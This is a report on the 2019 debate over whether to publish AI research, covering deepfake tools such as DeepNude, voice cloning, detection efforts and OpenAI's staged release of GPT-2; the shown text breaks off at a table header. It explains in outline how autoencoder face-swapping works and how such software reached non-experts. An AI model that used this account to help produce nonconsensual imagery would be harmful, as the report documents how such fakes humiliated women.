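# The 2019 Debate over Publishing AI Research: Deepfakes, GPT-2 and Gender Inference

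## How AI research was shared before 2019

In 2019, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publicly debated whether to release some of their work in full, in part, late or not at all. Software for making deepfakes (images, videos or recordings that machine learning has made or altered to show something that never happened) had spread beyond the laboratories. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, declined to release the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Other researchers presented systems that guess a person's gender or face from their voice. AI researchers had expected one another to publish quickly and give the results away, and these cases put that norm in doubt.

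### What a research project produces

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, describes a typical AI research project. Researchers take a familiar kind of model, change its design or training, and compare its scores on standard tests with those of similar models. They produce a paper, the experiment's code, the trained model and sometimes a new dataset. These outputs differ greatly in how useful they are to outsiders, whether for good or harmful purposes.

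The model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a strength expressed as a number. These numbers are the model's parameters. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. The training code hides the next word of a passage, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the parameters settle at values that work, called the weights. Anyone with the weights and a short piece of code describing how the units connect can run the model immediately.

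Someone who has only the paper must still write the code, gather the data and pay for the training. Publishing the code saves them the programming, and publishing the dataset saves them the gathering. The dataset matters little when the text comes from public web pages, but a great deal when a company collected it privately. Publishing the weights saves them the training itself, which for a large model can take many weeks of computing and cost thousands of dollars or more. Shevlane roughly describes a trained model as the sum of code, data and compute (processing power). If a laboratory publishes its paper and code but keeps the weights, the main obstacle for others is therefore the expense of training, which they can pay.

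How much protection that gives depends on who the others are. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have found it themselves. Each part of a release helps different people. An original insight helps strong teams that had just missed it. Code helps weaker programmers, since strong ones could rebuild it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford training.

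Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, sort the dangers in a similar way. They call finished software a product hazard, because it opens misuse to people with almost no skill, or with so little motive that they would act only for fun. Models, code and training data are a data hazard, useful to people with some technical ability but no good researchers to call on. News that something can be done, such as cloning a voice for telephone fraud, is an attention hazard. A laboratory can create this hazard by announcing what it has built, even if it keeps the files private. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that silence also has a drawback, since telephone companies and web platforms may need some public alarm before they pay for defences.

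### The default of openness

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which NeurIPS and ICML are among the most prestigious. Authors submit papers of about eight pages, other researchers review them for scientific merit, and the conference puts the accepted ones on its website. Authors often also post a copy on arXiv, a free online archive that does not require peer review. They put code and models on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and reviewers view papers that link to them favorably. Once the work is public, Shevlane notes, authors can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the idea. Before 2019, reviewers asked whether the model performed as claimed and whether the paper cited the right literature. The review procedure did not require them to assess risks to society.

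Researchers had good reasons to share their work openly. A reader who downloads a model can check whether it does what the paper claims, and the code serves much the same purpose as a biologist's laboratory notebook. Openness also lets researchers build on one another's work, which matters in a field where most papers make small, narrow improvements to earlier ones. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that has drawn up guidance on publication, adds that openness helps technology reach the public instead of serving only private gain. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that secrecy could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over the technology. Researchers also had a career incentive to publish, because employers hire and promote them on their published papers.

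Many AI researchers felt strongly about open publication even before GPT-2. In 2018, as Whittlestone and Ovadya recall, researchers protested against the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* because it would not be free to read. Even so, few laboratories always published a system that others could run, and many left out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Google's researchers, for example, worked with JFT-300M, a private collection of labelled images that outsiders could not have. Withholding work on grounds of public safety was new in 2019, however, and Shevlane knows of no earlier attempt to build that concern into the way the field shares its work.

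### Restraint in computer security and biology

Other sciences had faced this problem long before, calling it dual-use research. *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, defines this as research yielding "new technologies or information with the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications". Because that definition, taken literally, covers much of science, the board focuses on a narrower class, "dual use research of concern", whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

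In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells its maker first and publishes only after the maker has released a repair, called a patch. People in the field call this coordinated or responsible disclosure, and the wait is often only about a month. The custom took years of argument to establish. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disrupted the early internet. When researchers at Berkeley recovered its code, the Department of Defense reportedly urged them not to publish it. Many security experts later argued for open publication, saying that it makes companies repair their software faster.

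According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the arrangement suits software well because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates, and because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He knew of no complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. AI researchers later argued about whether their work was more like software flaws or locks. The Partnership on AI noticed early that a method for making realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to warn.

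In biology there may be no patch for a published danger. In the autumn of 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two manuscripts about H5N1, a dangerous strain of bird flu. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had each produced mutations that let the virus travel through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. The board wanted to warn the world without revealing how to make the virus, so in December it advised publication with certain details removed. Its main worry was bioterrorism. According to Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it also feared that full papers would draw more laboratories to the virus and make an accidental release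 more likely.

Three months later the board changed its mind. The researchers had presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and had revised their manuscripts. In March the members voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. They were split partly over whether the mutations produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The majority held that they did not appear to, while the minority concluded from Fouchier's manuscript that they did. The members also disagreed about how much publication would help defenders. The majority expected it to improve surveillance of flu in animals and people, but the minority replied that existing surveillance could not catch such a strain before it spread. In an April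 statement on the board's review, Francis Collins (2012), the director of the National Institutes of Health, announced that the US government agreed with publication.

Redacting a paper, whether on flu or another subject, requires somebody to decide who may see the parts the journal leaves out, and NSABB found that there was still no workable way to do this. The board also thought the manuscript stage was far too late to start asking about misuse. A new US policy was meant to raise the question earlier, but only for research that the United States funds.

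Researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada, funded by the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals, built the complete horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, and the journal *PLOS ONE* published their account on 19 January 2018. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox, whose known stocks are kept in secure storage in Russia and the United States. Noyce and Evans (2018) conceded in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method for assembling horsepox, including their own, could be used to construct variola. They added that synthetic biology had already undermined the protection of locked storage, as the earlier reconstruction of poliovirus had shown.

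Inglesby (2018) argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* that the horsepox paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox, and that its benefits, mainly a promised new smallpox vaccine, did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Thiel (2018), the paper's academic editor, argued in *Synthetic viruses* that the likelihood of smallpox returning had not changed much. Inglesby, Thiel and the horsepox researchers had this exchange in *PLOS Pathogens* in October 2018, nine months after the method went online. They were arguing about how much one more publication adds to what a determined reader could already do, a question AI researchers debated for much of 2019.

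### Warnings from within AI

AI had no equivalent of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), and Western governments took no part in deciding what AI researchers published. Some researchers had nonetheless begun to worry about misuse. In 2016 Ian Goodfellow, a well-known AI researcher, wrote that malicious use by people was the most important issue in AI safety. Much of the discussion at the time concerned machines that might pursue goals of their own. Shevlane found no earlier use of the phrase "malicious use of AI".

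In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published a much longer treatment, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which reported the findings of a workshop held in Oxford a year before. The 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI and groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They called AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. For example, a program that searches software for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. They also noted that other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. They therefore asked whether researchers should "abstain from or merely delay publishing of some findings" for security reasons, but left the question open.

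Brundage and colleagues saw a range of choices between full release and silence. The less a group shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which hinders misuse but also slows honest research. They wanted the field to study risk assessment before publication and the sharing of sensitive results within a trusted circle. They also raised the option of letting people use a model on its developer's servers without receiving the weights, which this report calls hosted access. They gave voice imitation software, which can mimic a particular person, as an example of a capability perhaps too risky to publish in full.

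*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, cautioned that well-funded adversaries could steal restricted code, but said a combination of measures would probably reduce the danger from less capable ones. It also warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial. OpenAI's blog post about the report, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI*, listed risk assessment and selective sharing among the possible solutions. A separate 2018 proposal called for peer reviewers to ask authors about the harms of their work as well as its benefits.

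OpenAI soon went further in its charter, a statement of principles from the same year. It wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent laboratory was arguing this in public. The prediction takes up part of one sentence, and OpenAI did not specify which results would be too dangerous to publish or who would decide. The rest of the field had not agreed to any limits on publishing.

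CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the arguments of 2019 to GPT-2, whose release OpenAI spread over nine months while the other cases unfolded around it:

- 14 February: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases only a small version.
- May: OpenAI releases a medium-sized version and says that larger ones will follow in stages.
- May: A University of Washington team presents Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news.
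- May: Researchers publish Speech2Face, a system that produces a picture of a face from a recording of a voice.
- June: The maker of DeepNude, an app that generates fake nude images of women, withdraws it after press coverage.
- June: Connor Leahy, who had announced his own copy of GPT-2 and a plan to release it, decides to keep it private.
- August: OpenAI releases a large version, and two master's students at Brown University publish their own replication.
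- September: The software company Salesforce releases CTRL, a comparable language model, in full.
- November: OpenAI releases the largest version of GPT-2.

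## Deepfake software and the people it harmed

Deepfakes are named after an anonymous user of the discussion site Reddit. On 2 November 2017 this user, "deepfakes", opened a forum for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, *The State of Deepfakes*, 2019). According to *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), the program behind the videos had not appeared in any academic paper, so no reviewer or laboratory had a chance to hold it back. However, its author had worked with open-source software, and later programmers borrowed much more directly from published research.

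### How a face swap works

The original 2017 program needs many pictures of two people, A and B. It crops out the faces, lines them up, and trains an autoencoder for each person, which is a pair of neural networks called an encoder and a decoder. Each face is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. The encoder reduces these to 1,024 numbers, and the decoder uses them to rebuild an approximation of the face. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt face and the original.

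A and B share one encoder, E, but have separate decoders, D_A and D_B. Training pushes D_A(E(a)) towards a for every picture a of the first person, and D_B(E(b)) towards b for every picture b of the second. Because both decoders use its output, the encoder tends to record what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as lighting, angle and expression. Each decoder draws only one person, so it learns that person's fixed features.

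To make the swap, the program encodes a picture of A and passes the result to B's decoder. The output, D_B(E(a)), is B's face with A's expression and lighting. The program repeats this for every frame and merges the new faces back into the video.

Squeezing the face into 1,024 numbers also made early deepfakes blurry, because so short a list cannot hold fine detail. A longer list holds more, but it also keeps A's own features, so the result starts to look like A. A hand in front of the face could leave a frame unswapped or give the face a double outline. Later programmers worked on these faults. The survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) describes FaceSwap-GAN, whose decoders also draw a mask that helps the program handle objects in front of the face.

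The time needed to train a model limited misuse at first. Afchar and colleagues estimated that a realistic result took several days of training on conventional processors. Each model worked only for the pair of faces it was trained on, as *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) notes, so a user who wanted to target a new victim had to train another.

### From a script to an app

In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, which gave the method a graphical interface. Anyone who could install the program and supply pictures could now use it, The Next Web (2018) reported, and the forum had grown to 15,000 members within six weeks. FakeApp ran on TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning toolkit. The forum had 91,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it on 7 February, according to Nextgov's *Google Gave the World Powerful AI Tools, and the World Made Porn* (2018).

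The software remained available after the forum closed because the original code was already on GitHub, where other programmers improved it. By mid-2019, one face-swapping project there had about 20,000 stars, the site's mark of approval. Ajder and colleagues found 20 forums and communities for making deepfakes. They also found people selling deepfakes to customers with no skill in making them. One website required 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing. Prices started at $2.99 a video, and a seller of cloned voices charged $10 for 50 words.

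DeepNude, an app that appeared on 23 June 2019, used a single photograph of a clothed woman to produce a fake picture of her naked in 30 seconds on an ordinary computer. The free version covered the picture with a large watermark, while the $50 version only stamped "FAKE" in a corner. The app did not work on men, and when reporters at the technology site Motherboard tried a man's photograph, it drew him with a vulva.

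The app's maker, who asked to go by Alberto, said in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* (Cole, 2019) that he had built it on pix2pix, an open-source method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Pix2pix learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as the outline of a cat into a realistic cat. It trains two networks against each other, one to produce pictures and the other to tell them from real ones. Alberto had started studying the basics of AI about two years earlier. After learning that such networks could turn a daytime photograph into a night one, he guessed that they could also undress people, and trained his on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women. That puts him roughly in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

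Motherboard published Cole's article on 26 June, and the resulting traffic knocked DeepNude's website offline. The makers withdrew the app the next day. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote in a statement quoted in BBC News' *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. They added that they did not want to make money this way. They promised refunds and asked owners not to share their copies. Three weeks later, according to Ajder and colleagues, the makers sold the business to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

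The withdrawal failed because the app ran on users' own machines after downloading its trained model, 2.1 gigabytes in three files, from a rented server. The makers switched the server off, but people had already saved the files. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) found copies on file-sharing networks within days, with the model included and the watermarks removed. One chat server offering the software had more than 20,000 members. If Alberto had kept the model on his own machines and sent customers only the pictures, he could have shut it off, though somebody else might later have trained another.

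Thalen reported in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos* that copies of DeepNude kept spreading despite GitHub's ban. In July, Poynter (2019) retold the story of a woman named Rose and blamed the app. Rose, a 27-year-old in Singapore, had found an old photograph of herself on a sex forum, altered so that she appeared naked.

### The Deeptrace count

*The State of Deepfakes* came from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed detection software and so had a commercial interest in the problem. Its staff counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Pornography made up 96% of the 2019 total. The four biggest specialist sites for which the company had figures had drawn 134 million video views. "We didn't find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man," Ajder told IEEE Spectrum in *World's First Deepfake Audit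 Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

The staff searched large pornography sites for the word "deepfake", collected every video on the specialist sites, and checked dedicated channels on YouTube. The total therefore covers videos that people had labelled and posted publicly on the English-speaking internet. It excludes videos shared privately and still images, which were all that DeepNude made. Two of the specialist sites may also have included some videos edited without AI.

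Deeptrace reported that 99% of the women in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment, a figure that deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Its staff identified the women by taking names from video titles and looking them up in Wikidata, a public database that covers famous people well. This method would be unlikely to identify a woman who wasn't famous, such as somebody's former girlfriend.

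The only harm from deepfakes documented at scale in 2019 was sexual, and its victims were women. There was less evidence of political harm. In Gabon, soldiers who attempted a coup in January 2019 cited the strange look of President Ali Bongo's New Year video, which many people had called a deepfake. In Malaysia, a minister's supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Experts found no sign of manipulation in either video. The year's most notorious doctored clip, in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words, was made without AI by slowing down the footage. An insurer said that criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice to defraud a British energy firm of $243,000, but nobody released a recording to prove that a machine had made the voice.

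### What researchers released in 2019

Meanwhile, three groups showed much better ways of faking a person, and each set slightly different limits on what it would publish.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019), from Samsung's AI centre in Moscow, removed the need for hundreds of pictures. The system first trains on videos of many different speakers. One network learns to summarise a person's appearance as a list of numbers, and another learns to draw that person from the list and a sketch of where the eyes, nose and mouth should be. A third scores the drawings for realism. After this long training, a handful of photographs is enough to adjust the system to a new face. Even one photograph gives a reasonable result, and the group animated the Mona Lisa.

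The Samsung researchers published the paper but no code or trained model. In *Talking Heads*, ShuangLiu1992, an outside programmer who set out to rebuild the system, complained that the paper also left out many details. In public, the researchers hardly sounded worried. Digital Trends' *Samsung's new A.I. software makes generating fake videos even easier* quotes their reply to critics that Hollywood had made fake videos for a century, similar networks had been available for several years, and making special effects available to everyone had on balance done good.

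*Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (Fried, Tewari et al., 2019), from a Stanford-led project, describes a program that lets an editor change what a person says on video by retyping the transcript. The program breaks the new words into sounds and searches the recording for moments when the speaker's mouth made matching shapes. To produce "fox", for example, it joins parts of "viper" and "ox". It fits these movements to a three-dimensional model of the face, and a neural network turns the rough result into realistic frames. In a test with 138 people, viewers rated the edited clips as real 59.6% of the time. They rated genuine clips as real only about 81% of the time, because they knew the study concerned video editing. The best results needed about an hour of footage of the speaker, which is hard to find for most people other than public figures such as politicians.

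Fried and colleagues wrote that edited videos should make clear that they are synthetic and that performers should consent to changes. They also defended publishing the technical details, arguing that these would help researchers who work on forgery detection. But Digne found no code when she tried to check whether others could reproduce the work, in a review titled *Text-based editing of talking-head video*. A follow-up paper, *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (2020), repeats the argument but concedes that guidelines alone will not stop people who mean harm.

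In May 2019, the AI company Dessa posted a video in which a synthetic copy of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice says he wants to form a chimpanzee hockey team. Dessa declined to release the model, code or data. It listed possible misuses, including scam calls, harassment and the impersonation of politicians, according to Vice's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds So Real It's Scary*. The Vice reporter took Dessa's test and correctly identified seven of eight clips as real or fake. HotHardware's *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI* reports that Dessa thought others would inevitably build such systems and presented its own as a warning. Dessa later described the general design in Wevolver's *We just created the deepest deepfake yet* and said it had used eight hours of clean audio.

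Unlike Alberto, none of the three groups released software that a stranger could run. They did reveal, to differing degrees, how to build such software and that it worked.

### How research turns into harm

Ovadya and Whittlestone discuss such choices in their July 2019 paper. They sort the dangers into product, data and attention hazards, and use voice cloning as an example to trace the steps between a laboratory result and regular misuse.

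Misuse begins with awareness. A swindler has to learn that voice cloning exists, believe that it would help, and perhaps persuade a boss to pay for it. Deployment then depends on how much skill the job takes, how easily someone can reproduce the system from what its makers published, whether they can remove any safeguards, and whether the tool fits into what criminals already do. Telephone fraud is an established trade, and in the United States a caller can easily fake the number that appears on the victim's phone, so swindlers could readily add a cloned voice to their calls. The last step is sustained use, and criminals will drop the trick if it earns too little or gets them caught.

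Ovadya and Whittlestone compare this progress to a ratchet because once a tool is easy to use and has proved useful to abusers, nobody can take back access to it. They therefore reject the argument that a technique must be safe because no one has misused it yet. Face2Face, a 2016 method for transferring one person's expressions to another person's face, had caused little trouble in three years, which they attribute to no one having made it into a convenient product. DeepNude, by contrast, packaged a method that had been public for two years.

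Their remedy is to stop treating release as a yes-or-no question. They set out choices about what to release, when and to whom, which a research group can combine:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What | A program that runs; a program that others can modify; source code; training data; trained models; a paper with more or less detail; ideas for harmful uses |
| When | At once; on a fixed date; after regular reviews of the risk; after an outside event, such as someone else's replication; in stages of increasing power |
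| To whom | Everyone; people whose requests the researchers approve one by one; people or organisations that have passed an audit; groups of researchers who trust one another |

Developers can also build safeguards into a tool, such as a watermark, a central record of every altered file, or a check on consent. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made users read particular phrases out loud so that they could not simply upload recordings of somebody else. Ovadya and Whittlestone say none of these safeguards is perfect, and the people who cracked DeepNude removed its watermarks in less than two weeks.

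Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledge several reasons why holding research back might not work. Two harmless papers can become dangerous in combination, and progress often comes in steps too small for any one to seem worth stopping. Some fields aim at abilities that are inherently open to abuse, since a program that converses convincingly can also manipulate. A group that withholds its work may also just fall behind one that publishes. Ovadya and Whittlestone still think delay could be worthwhile if it gives others time to build defences. They recommend no particular option, but they want funding for organisations that could vet requests for access, because researchers at the time often judged strangers by searching for their names on Google.

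### The case for publishing anyway

Alberto made the most familiar argument for release. He told Cole that Photoshop could already do what DeepNude did, and that if he didn't build the app, someone else would within a year. The Samsung researchers and Dessa defended their own work with much the same argument.

This claim was true of experts but much weaker for everyone else. Cole estimated that a skilled editor would need several minutes to make such a picture by hand, and most people are not skilled editors. DeepNude's makers reported 95,464 active users in June, although the app was on sale for less than a week that month. Few of those users are likely to have been making such pictures in Photoshop the month before.

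The argument from defence is better, because researchers who build a detector (a program that estimates whether a machine made a recording) need fakes to train it on and some idea of how forgers produce them. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) compares deepfake code with code for breaking into computers, which security researchers study to block attacks. GitHub therefore allows software with both good and bad uses and bars projects that are actively harmful. This rule is hard to enforce. NCOSE (2024), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, counted 20% more "nudification" projects on GitHub than in May 2023.

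Detection research also may not need the tools to be public. When Afchar and colleagues built one of the first deepfake detectors in 2018, they downloaded 175 forged videos from the internet rather than making their own. For Face2Face, they used an existing collection of more than a thousand forgeries, although the Face2Face researchers had never shared their code. Detection researchers need many examples, but a laboratory can supply them without releasing the software that makes them.

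### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook tried this on a large scale. In September 2019 it announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities. Facebook paid 3,426 actors, who agreed to let it alter their faces, and produced more than 100,000 short clips, some genuine and some faked by several methods. Contestants trained their detectors on these clips and competed for a share of $1 million. More than 2,000 people took part.

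The best detector correctly classified 82.56% of the clips that contestants could use to check their progress. The final ranking used 10,000 clips that no contestant had seen, including some from outside Facebook's own collection. The winning detector, by the machine-learning engineer Selim Seferbekov, classified 65.18% of these correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Afchar and colleagues had reported more than 98% two years earlier, but their training and test faces came from the same small collection. A detector picks up the flaws of the forgeries it trains on, and a new method has different flaws. The challenge gave defenders about as much help as they could have asked for, and the best of them still misjudged a third of the videos. [How far this also holds for machine-written text is a question that the fake-news generator Grover raised in 2019.]

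Even a perfect detector would not have helped Rose much. DeepNude's pictures humiliated people even though the software stamped them with the word "FAKE". Detection matters when a forger needs the audience to believe the forgery, as in fraud and politics, but most people were not using deepfakes that way.

### The record since 2019

Sexual abuse has remained the best-documented harm, and it has moved from celebrities to ordinary people. In October 2020 Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that made a fake nude from any photograph a user sent it, probably with a version of DeepNude's code. Fake nudes of more than 100,000 women had appeared in public channels by that summer. In a poll of the bot's users, most said they were interested in women they knew. In 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a similar app on more than 20 local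 girls. In January 2026 regulators in several countries began investigating the social network X, whose users had been asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs.

Reports of fraud using deepfaked voices and video were unproven in 2019, but such fraud did occur later. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues but were all deepfakes.

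Later events gave less support to fears about elections. There were real attempts to deceive voters, such as a telephone call in January 2024 in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. But when the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from that year's elections around the world, they found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, as the slowed-down Pelosi video had been.

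In 2019, the year DeepNude was released, the lawyer Carrie Goldberg told Cole that most American state laws against "revenge porn" did not cover deepfakes, because the naked body was not the victim's own, and that federal law shielded the platforms. The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, addresses both gaps. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic forgeries, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's report. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a system for this. The Act does not prohibit writing or sharing software that makes such forgeries.

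## GPT-2: how OpenAI staged its release

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, released a small version that day, and withheld the full version until November. It had built the model in its own laboratory and spent months discussing what to do with it before outsiders knew it existed. By contrast, the programmers behind deepfakes and DeepNude answered to nobody, and the public learned of their software only after it was in circulation.

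### What GPT-2 could do

The full GPT-2 is a neural network with 1.5 billion parameters. Given a passage of text, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. To write an article, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until the article is finished. OpenAI's program drew only from a short list of the most likely words, a method called top-k sampling, because a single rare word can make the rest of the text less coherent.

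OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It wanted pages that somebody had found worth reading, so it collected those linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of "karma", the site's measure of approval. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters and training data of GPT, its model from the year before.

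GPT-2 used the transformer, a network design from 2017 that GPT and Google's BERT also used. Shevlane judges that the quality of its writing was new even though the basic methods were not. Researchers often measure a language model by its perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 would score 20. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.48. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from all the text before it, GPT-2 cut the perplexity from 99 to 8.6. It got 63% of those words right, compared with 59% for the previous best system and more than 95% for people. It had no special training for either test. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though far less well than programs built for those jobs.

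Most people who heard about GPT-2 heard about its unicorn story. OpenAI gave the model two sentences about scientists who discover a herd of unicorns in the Andes that speak perfect English. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report, though it gave the unicorns four horns. It named the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" and introduced Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, who comes across their valley. Shevlane points out that the model had learned more than grammar, since a scientist working in the Andes might well have such a name and employer.

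OpenAI estimated that about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Anyone who wanted a convincing article therefore had to generate several and choose one, which matters when interpreting later tests of how well GPT-2 could deceive readers.

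A user could get more control by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller body of text so that it takes on that text's subject and style. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and type of product. The demonstration was harmless, but someone could obviously use the same method to write fake reviews.

### The announcement

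On 14 February OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, code for generating text with it, and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It said people might misuse such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

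OpenAI called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security. The term fits GPT-2 loosely at best, since there was no flaw for a manufacturer to patch and OpenAI named no event that would end the wait. OpenAI hoped to gain time for a discussion. It admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the work, and argued only that withholding the files would limit how many groups could do so at first. It also wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

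OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was much more hesitant than the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people often attribute to the company but which does not appear in the announcement. The press, however, told the story in terms close to that phrase. MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), described a model so good at producing fake news that its makers had decided not to release it.

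OpenAI released the small model under an ordinary open-source licence, with an added request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and make clear when they had used it to generate text. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce this. A member of OpenAI's policy team told him that licences are hard to enforce around the world, for example against authoritarian governments. Once the weights were out, OpenAI could not practically control their use, so its only real decision was when to release them.

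### Why OpenAI held the model back

Shevlane interviewed several people at OpenAI under pseudonyms. The fullest account comes from a senior member he calls Cameron, who spoke to him after the public argument. Staff had played with GPT-2 during its development throughout 2018 and had begun asking outsiders whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Nobody was sure, but many who saw samples were alarmed. Some told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections in November 2018. A colleague of Cameron's recalled the disinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

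The model kept improving as training went on. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport generating fake news about the British prime minister, Theresa May, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted samples to colleagues, noting which had come out on the first attempt so that nobody would think they were all hand-picked. People at OpenAI became much more alarmed. The midterms were over by then, so they cannot explain why OpenAI withheld the model in February, though they may explain why it was in no hurry in the autumn.

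A second motive had less to do with GPT-2 itself. OpenAI had said in its charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and some of its staff wanted to act on that while little was at stake. Cameron described the thinking this way: "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" Cameron argued that AI was advancing quickly, that researchers who waited to change their publication norms until a model was plainly dangerous would not be ready, and that it was better to start when doing so would "seem like a big joke". Another member of the policy team agreed that there was "some symbolism" in the decision. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made much the same case in public, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

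OpenAI also feared that Google would release a similar text generator first. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post on a related model, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting possible uses. Cameron and others read it and concluded that such generators were about to appear with no warning attached. "Google's definitely not going to do a crazy release philosophy here," Cameron recalled thinking. If another laboratory had released a comparable model, OpenAI would have had nothing left to withhold. Going first also let OpenAI set the terms of the discussion.

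These motives partly conflict. A lab worried mainly about harm would withhold its most harmful model, while a lab that wanted to rehearse would choose a model whose release would do little damage if the rehearsal failed. The interviews suggest that OpenAI had both aims and was unsure how much harm GPT-2 could do. That uncertainty makes the episode hard to judge, because the rehearsal could count as a success even if no harm followed.

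### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI named its approach "staged release", though it had not mentioned stages in February. It would publish a family of models gradually, smallest first, so that people had time to study each one and see how others used it. OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected these figures to 124, 355 and 774 million without changing the models.

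| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
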